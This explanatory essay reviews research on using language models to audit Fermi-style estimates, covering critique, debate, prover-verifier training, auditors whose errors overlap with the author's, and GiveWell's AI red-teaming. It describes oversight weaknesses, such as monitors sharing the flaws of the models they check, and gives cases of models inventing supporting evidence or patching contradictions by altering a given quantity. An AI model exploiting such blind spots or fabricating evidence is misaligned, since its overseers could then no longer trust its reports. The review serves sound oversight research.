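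Yu broke 145 claims by changing one feature of each, such as a charge or the sign of a term, and asked language models to repair them. Allowing up to five attempts, with the program controlling when to stop, raised the success rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-chat and 7.1 points for Qwen-plus over a single attempt. Telling the models which tests had failed added another 8.7 points for Qwen-plus but made no detectable difference for DeepSeek-chat.

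Passing means only that the tests found no inconsistency, which doesn't prove the duality. The experiment can't show how many errors the tests miss, because Yu kept a broken claim only if the program had rejected it.

Rough estimates can also be tested for consistency. Muehlhauser's number of towns fails because the towns would contain more people than the country, and the Cerrillos water figure fails because it was too low to keep anyone alive. Such tests catch unit and scale errors that imply something impossible. A misapplied bound would be caught only if somebody had written a test for the bound's conditions.

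### Make the model state its assumptions

A test of that kind requires someone to state the conditions first. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that left its assumptions unstated. In the problem, a ball rolls along a horizontal track from A to B and then down a quarter circle into an electric field. The model wrote that the heights of A and B differ by the circle's radius, although they are equal. It then derived a negative value for the square of a speed, which is impossible. It removed the contradiction by setting the electric field to zero rather than correcting the height.

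Their remedy is a training method. The model first lists the objects and constraints in the problem, the equations that follow from them, and a plan. Part of its reward depends on how closely this list matches a correct one. It then writes its solution as pseudocode, which a second model turns into a program. A checker runs the program and tests three things:

- whether the results obey physical laws such as conservation of energy;
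- whether the intermediate values agree with the final answer;
- whether the output changes as it should when an input changes.

On PhysReason, a set of 1,200 physics problems, the method raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 30.0% to 47.9%. The best competing training method reached 37.1%. On a second, harder set of problems, the scores were 18.5% before training, 29.0% with the new method and 23.8% with the best competing method.

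Yang and colleagues base the method on the idea that "verifying a physical claim is often easier than deriving it". That is convincing for conservation laws and dimensions, where a short calculation can expose a violation, but less convincing for bounds. To judge whether the Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for each nanometre of wire, Cannell's critics had to work out how wires lose energy. Even on exam-style problems, the checker had a false-positive rate of 15.8%, mostly because it missed errors such as a wrong final simplification.

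The experiments trained models to solve problems, and the training needed a correct list of assumptions for each one. They therefore don't show that stating assumptions improves an audit. But an auditor can borrow the format by writing a bound's conditions next to the conclusion:

- Conditions: the data travels over this link, and nobody compresses it.
- Conclusion: the archive cannot reach the data centre in less than about 90 days.

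The conclusion doesn't mention the link, so the mismatch is now easy to see. The auditor can also change one assumption at a time. Doubling the link's speed would lower the minimum to 45 days, and the minimum would no longer apply if the archive went by van.

This method targets misapplied bounds more directly than the others here. It can also expose a scale error, because a reader who sees "one hospital makes 110,000 scans a day" written out may question it. It helps little with arithmetic errors, and it catches unit errors only if the auditor lists the unit of every input. The main risk is that the auditor leaves out the condition that matters, since models often overlook missing information.

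### Train the model to criticise

Training on human reviews seems to teach a model little about finding errors. OpenReviewer-8B, which was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1.1% of Zubeldia and colleagues' planted errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, the field its training reviews came from. Both scores are close to zero, though comparing them with frontier models' scores isn't fair to the method because those models are far larger.

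*ProReviewer* (2026) did better with a model of the same size that gathers evidence before it writes a review. The model found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, while a prompted system built on a model about fifty times as large found 21%. Numerical inconsistencies were among its most common misses. It also sometimes recorded an error in its working log but left it out of the review, so an auditor's notes may be worth reading along with its verdict.

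Training a model to criticise can also make it too likely to change correct answers. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* describes a model trained on 935 problems to correct wrong solutions and leave right ones alone. In one test it fixed five answers and broke 26, lowering accuracy from 82.6% to 71.2%. It had learned to solve each problem again instead of making a small correction. *ReCrit* (2026) tries to prevent this by rewarding a model both for correcting wrong answers and for keeping right ones under criticism. This improved the accuracy of models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on science questions with definite answers, which are a much easier setting than open-ended estimates.

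Training data is also a problem. Planted errors are easy to produce in bulk, but the Sudoku experiment showed that a model that learns to find them may still miss natural ones.

A cheaper option is to put examples of criticised mistakes into the prompt. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from small models, had another model criticise them, and gave the answers and criticisms to a larger model from the same family. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 59.2% on mathematics benchmarks with these examples and 56.3% with five ordinary worked solutions, though the experiment measured problem-solving rather than auditing. They also found that small and large models in a family tend to make the same types of mistake, which is a reason to choose a second auditor from a different family.

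Training could in principle teach a model to find all four flaws, given enough examples of each. There is no evidence yet that it does, because none of these studies reports separate results for unit errors, scale errors or misapplied bounds.

For now, the evidence better supports choosing a stronger model. With the same one-sentence prompt, the best and worst of the three frontier models Zubeldia and colleagues tested differed by about 50 points. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, without special training, found more than half of 29 equation and proof errors in 26 retracted papers.

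### A procedure for a rough estimate

The table lists the most useful checks in the order an auditor would do them. The independent estimate comes late because auditors in the physics experiment often passed flawed steps when they had a wrong answer they believed was right. Nobody has tested the whole sequence on rough estimates, and the evidence in the last column comes from related tasks.

| Step | Flaws it can catch | Support |
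| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Number the steps, give every quantity a unit, and write down the decision that depends on the result. | None directly, but later steps need it | Only reasonable |
| 2. Recalculate each line from the stated inputs with a program that carries units, allowing for rounding. | Arithmetic and unit errors | Evidence that running code finds more numerical errors in some papers; the tolerance is a guess |
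| 3. Convert inputs and results into quantities with a narrow known range, such as litres per person per day. | Unit and scale errors | Some evidence: this exposed the Cerrillos error, but a simple range check missed most errors in medical physics |
| 4. Write the conditions, direction, quantity and tightness of each bound next to the conclusion, and look for a way around the conditions. | Misapplied bounds | Only reasonable |
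| 5. Ask a strong model for errors, naming all four flaws and telling it to ignore guesses that are off by less than a factor of three. | All four in principle | Evidence for asking for specific errors, but not for this wording |
| 6. Repeat step 5 with a model from another family and keep every objection from either model. | Flaws that one model misses | Evidence from proofs and whole papers |
| 7. Estimate the quantity independently, and investigate a gap of more than a factor of ten. | Large scale errors, and unit errors of that size | Evidence that this works only if the auditor's own estimates are accurate |
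| 8. Have a person check each objection, correct the step if it is wrong, and see whether the decision changes. | Removes false alarms and harmless errors | Evidence that false alarms are common; the check itself is only reasonable |

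## Could such audits help people oversee quantitative research?

If AI systems produce more research than people have time to check, people have to trade off the quality of oversight against the time it takes. An audit is worth having if it lets people find more flaws in the hours they have, even if it misses some that a careful reader would catch.

An expert might need half an hour to check the five lines of the hospital estimate and their assumptions, which is practical for one estimate but not for a thousand.

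### How much time would an audit save?

When Yeadon and colleagues tested Fable 5 on physics solutions without giving it the reference answer, it had a recall of 72.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. The table shows what those rates would mean for 1,000 rough estimates, depending on how many are flawed.

| Estimates flawed | Flaws flagged | Sound estimates flagged | Flaws missed | Flags that are real | Unflagged estimates that are flawed |
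| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7 | 39 | 3 | 16% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 73 | 35 | 27 | 67% | 3% |
| 30% | 218 | 27 | 82 | 89% | 11% |

If 1% of the estimates are flawed, only about one flag in six is real. Whether the audit is still useful depends on how long it takes to dismiss a false flag. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert needs 30 minutes to check an estimate from scratch and 10 minutes to check a flag. Checking all 1,000 estimates from scratch takes 500 hours. If ten are flawed, that is 50 hours per flaw, compared with about one hour per flaw when checking only the flags. If 100 are flawed, the times are five hours and 15 minutes per flaw, respectively. The audit therefore saves proportionally more time when flaws are rare, even though most of its flags are then false.

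The gain is also large when the expert's time is fixed. With 100 hours and no audit, the expert could read 200 estimates and would find about 20 of the 100 flaws. With the audit, the expert could check every flag in 18 hours, finding 73 flaws, and spend the other 82 hours reading unflagged estimates, which would turn up about five more. Finding all the remaining flaws would take hundreds of hours, which might be worth it for a decision about a bridge but not for most research.

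These figures assume that the expert never makes a mistake. They also depend on a specificity that is quite uncertain, because it corresponds to five false alarms in about 130 sound solutions. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 2% to 9%, so if 1% of estimates are flawed, anywhere from about one in three to one in thirteen flags could be real. Rough estimates might also cause more false alarms than physics solutions do, because they contain many harmless approximations.

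An auditor can also correctly flag an argument as flawed but name the wrong step. Across the eight auditors in the physics experiment, only about four in ten correct flags were for the right step. An expert who looked only at the named step would often find nothing wrong and might dismiss a real flaw. The expert therefore needs the auditor's reason as well as the step number, and should probably read the neighbouring steps too.

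Audits can't replace expert review in projects where missed flaws are unacceptable. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a benchmark of 436 calculations from textbooks. The automated auditors flagged too much, so the researchers treated each flag only as a suspicion, and an expert decided whether to repair, regenerate or remove the problem. The audits made the benchmark more reliable, but an expert still read every problem before release.

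If an AI agent needs an estimate to choose its next experiment, a review that takes a week also holds up the work, even if the reviewer spends only a few hours on it.

### Critique, debate and prover-verifier training

Researchers have proposed several ways to get more out of a supervisor's limited time and knowledge. The simplest is critique, in which a model points out possible flaws and a person decides whether they are real. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked summaries of texts. They found about 50% more flaws with model-written critiques than without them.

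An audit of a rough estimate is a critique if it identifies the faulty step and explains what is wrong with it. To help people oversee research, it mainly needs to raise few false alarms and make objections that a person can test. The critic may not have to be better than the author. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weaker models improved the answers of stronger ones, although poor critiques reduced the benefit. The stronger models revised their own answers, so the result doesn't show how much the same critiques would help a person.

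In debate, two models argue for opposite conclusions before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. One debater might argue that the hospital's copy takes 12 days, while the other points out that line 3 divides gigabytes by gigabits a second. The judge then only has to decide whether line 3 mixes units.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge might have to read. In their protocol:

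1. One debater writes out the result of every step in a calculation.
2. The other debater accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

If the calculation consists of s elementary logical steps with two inputs each, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The first term identifies the disputed step, and the other three bits are its output and two inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits.

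The proof assumes that the honest debater always finds the error and that everyone already knows which steps the calculation should contain. The second assumption is reasonable for the missing conversion from bytes to bits but fails for the hospital's misapplied bound, where the dispute is about whether the argument should have considered a van. A debater can still raise that objection, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge can settle it by checking one step.

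Experiments with real models suggest that much of the benefit comes from the critique alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model answer a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. For comparison, the judge heard only the answering model's defence. The critic raised the judge's score, an average of its performance on right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two.

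In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's statement to read. Leaving out the rebuttals had no measurable effect. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis, but it suggests an easy test to run before anyone relies on an auditor: whether the auditor beats the supervisor on estimates with known flaws, and whether the supervisor checks the auditor's claims.

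Debate also improves people's judgments, though not enough to make them reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. About half of the participants started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser who argued for one answer didn't help.

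The participants' accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. The layman who judged the dispute over the Landauer limit was in a similar position, though he had far more to read. Debates about units may be easier to judge because the judge can check a calculation, whereas these participants had to weigh factual claims about an unfamiliar subject.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. It seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding judges didn't reliably help the models, but a weighted vote among people raised the people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

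Prover-verifier training tries to make the work itself easier to check. A strong model, the prover, learns to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can judge correctly. The aim is a verifier with two properties:

- Completeness: it accepts the prover's solution whenever the answer is correct.
- Soundness: it rejects every solution with a wrong answer, however convincing.

To teach the verifier the difference, the prover writes correct solutions in one role and persuasive wrong ones in another.

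Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which a model trained this way solved 60% of school maths problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee instead leave the solver unchanged and train a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time and the originals 57.0%, while Kim and Lee's version of Kirchner's method reached 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

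The training also requires a way to tell which answers are correct, which is hard to define for rough estimates. If any total within a factor of ten of the truth counted as correct, the prover would get credit for an estimate with two errors that cancel. The verifier would need examples of sound and flawed estimates with each step labeled. With those examples, a prover might learn to state the unit of every number and the conditions for every bound, but nobody seems to have tried this.

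### Can a person confirm a flaw quickly?

All of these methods are more promising if people can recognise a flaw much faster than they can find it, which is often true of rough estimates. Once an auditor points out that 110,000 scans a day is more than one a second, or that a van could carry the hard drives, a reader needs only a minute to agree.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of evidence a witness. A witness proves an error, and a person can verify it by reading only a small part of the answer. They had eight models write mathematics questions for one another, answer them, and criticise the answers. Model judges decided whether each criticism was right, and when they disagreed, people with a master's degree or PhD decided. These people needed about 90 hours in total for an experiment with 352 questions and 2,464 attempted answers.

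When Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with models, the ranking of the eight competitors hardly changed. That was true even for GPT-3.5, which was much worse at answering the questions. Judging a specific criticism therefore seems to take much less ability than solving the problem, at least in mathematics. They caution against extending the method to contested fields such as policy analysis. An answer that survives every criticism can still be wrong, since the critics may all have missed the error.

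Missing conditions are harder to handle this way because there may be no faulty passage to point to. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tests whether models can audit the assumptions that allow a study to credit a policy with a change in emissions. GPT-4o caught 86–91% of the flaws when the study contained faulty evidence for an assumption, but only 45% when the evidence was missing. In the cases it missed, it usually answered "unknown" rather than approving the assumption. Those answers are still useful because a supervisor can treat each "unknown" as a reason to ask the researchers for more evidence.

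Sometimes an objection is clear but experts don't agree on the answer. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because the solution needs a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. An auditor who preferred one value could flag an estimate based on the other as a tenfold error. In Cannell's argument about wires, the choice of tile length changed the energy by a factor of 200, and checking the arithmetic further wouldn't have settled which length to use.

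In such cases the auditor can still help by working out the result for each defensible choice. If the conclusion holds for all of them, the supervisor doesn't have to decide who is right. If it doesn't, the estimate was less certain than it looked, and the supervisor knows which assumption to ask an expert about.

### Do the author and the auditor make the same mistakes?

An audit is less reassuring when the auditor tends to make the same mistakes as the author. Two studies from 2025 found that shared mistakes are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for more accurate models, and for models with the same developer or architecture.

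*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that also removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain most of the trend. If the trend continues, auditors will share more of the author's errors while people come to depend more on audits.

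Later work measures the overlap among models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Using the same formula as for repeated estimates, the ten are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if they ignored the shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.25 for pairs of open-weight models that judged the same claims, and suggests that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's writing.

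A correlation of this size weakens a second auditor but doesn't make it useless. Suppose two auditors each miss a share m of the flaws, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

With Fable 5's recall, the miss rate m is 0.274. Two independent auditors would both miss 7.5% of the flaws, and with a correlation of 0.25 they would both miss 12.5%. At that correlation, among 1,000 estimates with 100 flaws, the second auditor would find about 15 flaws that the first had missed. If their false alarms overlap to the same degree, the second auditor would also add about 25 false flags. At 10 minutes a flag, each extra flaw would take the expert about 27 minutes to find, which is still far less time than reading the unflagged estimates would take.

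The correlation could be higher for rough estimates, since two models' errors on Fermi problems correlated at 0.59. That figure describes the size of numerical errors, so it may not apply to missed flaws. If it did apply, the pair would miss 19% of flaws.

A different type of auditor may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised model built for making decisions. Some of these may not have been errors in the ordinary sense, because unstated conventions and disagreements among the human raters could also explain the pattern. Looking inside the models doesn't remove the shared errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* also tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Two probes accepted the same false claim less often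 than two models did (9.1% against 13.3%), but only because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as the models' errors.

Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of trusted examples to see which mistakes the judges share. For rough estimates, that would mean a few dozen expert-checked arguments with known flaws. If every available model misses the same type of flaw, people should look for that type themselves in a sample of unflagged estimates.

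### A competition for Fermi estimates

In February 2025 an online competition offered $300 for the best Fermi estimate and encouraged entrants to use AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each entry three times on surprise, relevance, robustness and quality, and the organisers averaged the results. They announced a winner, but a participant examining the web application that displayed the scores then found a calculation error. When the organisers redid the calculations, another entry's surprise score was much higher than they had thought, and that entry won. They paid an extra $100 for second place to make up for the confusion.

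The mistake was in the organisers' calculations, so it doesn't show that the model judged the entries badly. Software that collects and averages a model's verdicts is also part of the audit, and somebody has to check it. In this case, someone who had a reason to look found the error after the results were out.

Rewarding surprise is also risky for rough estimates, because a scale error makes a result more surprising. One entry claimed that doing the arithmetic for a short question and answer with a small language model (8 billion parameters) by hand would take as much labour as building a city of one to two million people. The entry assumed about two multiply-accumulate operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), then added overhead to reach 50 billion operations.

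But a multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication and one addition, so each parameter needs only about one. The usual figure of two per parameter counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so the entry seems to have mixed two units. The overhead is also small for such a short text. The right total is about 8 billion multiply-accumulate operations per token, and the estimate for the city's population falls to between 140,000 and 370,000.

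After o3-mini estimated how many lives larger donations to charity could save, another entrant asked a separate copy of the model to point out flaws in the estimate and gave the objections back to the first copy. Nobody measured whether this improved the estimate.

### How GiveWell uses models to criticise its estimates

GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a more serious trial. GiveWell is a non-profit that recommends and funds charities according to estimates of how much good they do per dollar. These estimates resemble Fermi estimates because they multiply uncertain factors, such as the number of people a programme reaches and how much it reduces their risk of dying.

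Between May and September 2025, GiveWell had AI models criticise its research on six types of programme, including bed nets, malaria vaccines and water chlorination. A model summarised the academic literature. GiveWell then used a second prompt to have the model list 20 to 30 possible criticisms, check whether GiveWell's report already covered each one, and select the 15 that were newest and most important. Preparing the material took about 15 minutes and reviewing the output took staff about an hour.

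About 15% of the criticisms were useful. With 15 criticisms per report, that is roughly one useful criticism for every 33 minutes of work. GiveWell's informal impression in December 2025 was that the share had risen to around 30%, which would halve the time per useful criticism. A hundred of these reviews would take 125 hours, which is little time for GiveWell, which reports elsewhere that its researchers spend more than 70,000 hours a year on such work.

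"Useful" here means worth investigating, which is a lower standard than a confirmed error. The published account describes 17 such issues. GiveWell hadn't considered six of them. It already knew about the other 11 but hadn't included them in the material it gave the models. Finding these 11 is some evidence that the models can spot real problems, but it doesn't show how many known problems they missed.

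Several of the useful criticisms concerned evidence used outside the conditions in which it was gathered, which is close to misapplying a bound. One was that floods make water cloudy, chlorine works less well in cloudy water, and none of the mortality trials had taken place in severe flood years, though GiveWell had not verified the last claim. Another concerned syphilis tests. If few people in a district have the disease, even a fairly specific test produces many false positives, for the same reason that most flags are false when few estimates are flawed.

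A third criticism was that GiveWell may be overestimating the effect of treating malnourished children. Programmes weigh children when they are admitted, often at their worst, and again when they leave. Some children would have gained weight without treatment, and GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate.

The models were much less reliable on details. One cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place to support a reasonable concern about chlorine dispensers. They also gave figures such as a 15–25% reduction in cost-effectiveness without a sound basis, perhaps because they couldn't work with GiveWell's large spreadsheets. A supervisor who accepted those figures would have replaced one unsupported estimate with another. The criticisms were least useful for bed nets, which GiveWell had already studied in depth.

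*GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, by an outside developer, attributes these failures to using a single prompt and proposes a six-stage process with several AI agents. This process might reduce invented evidence, but GiveWell's researchers would still have to judge which objections matter.

By August 2026 GiveWell had also developed a model to check its cost-effectiveness calculations for mistakes. GiveWell says the model, with human oversight, can catch errors that previously took tedious staff review to find, which frees some of the reviewers' time for other work. It reports "more limited success" with using AI to find weaknesses in the research itself, and gives no recall or false-alarm rate for either use.
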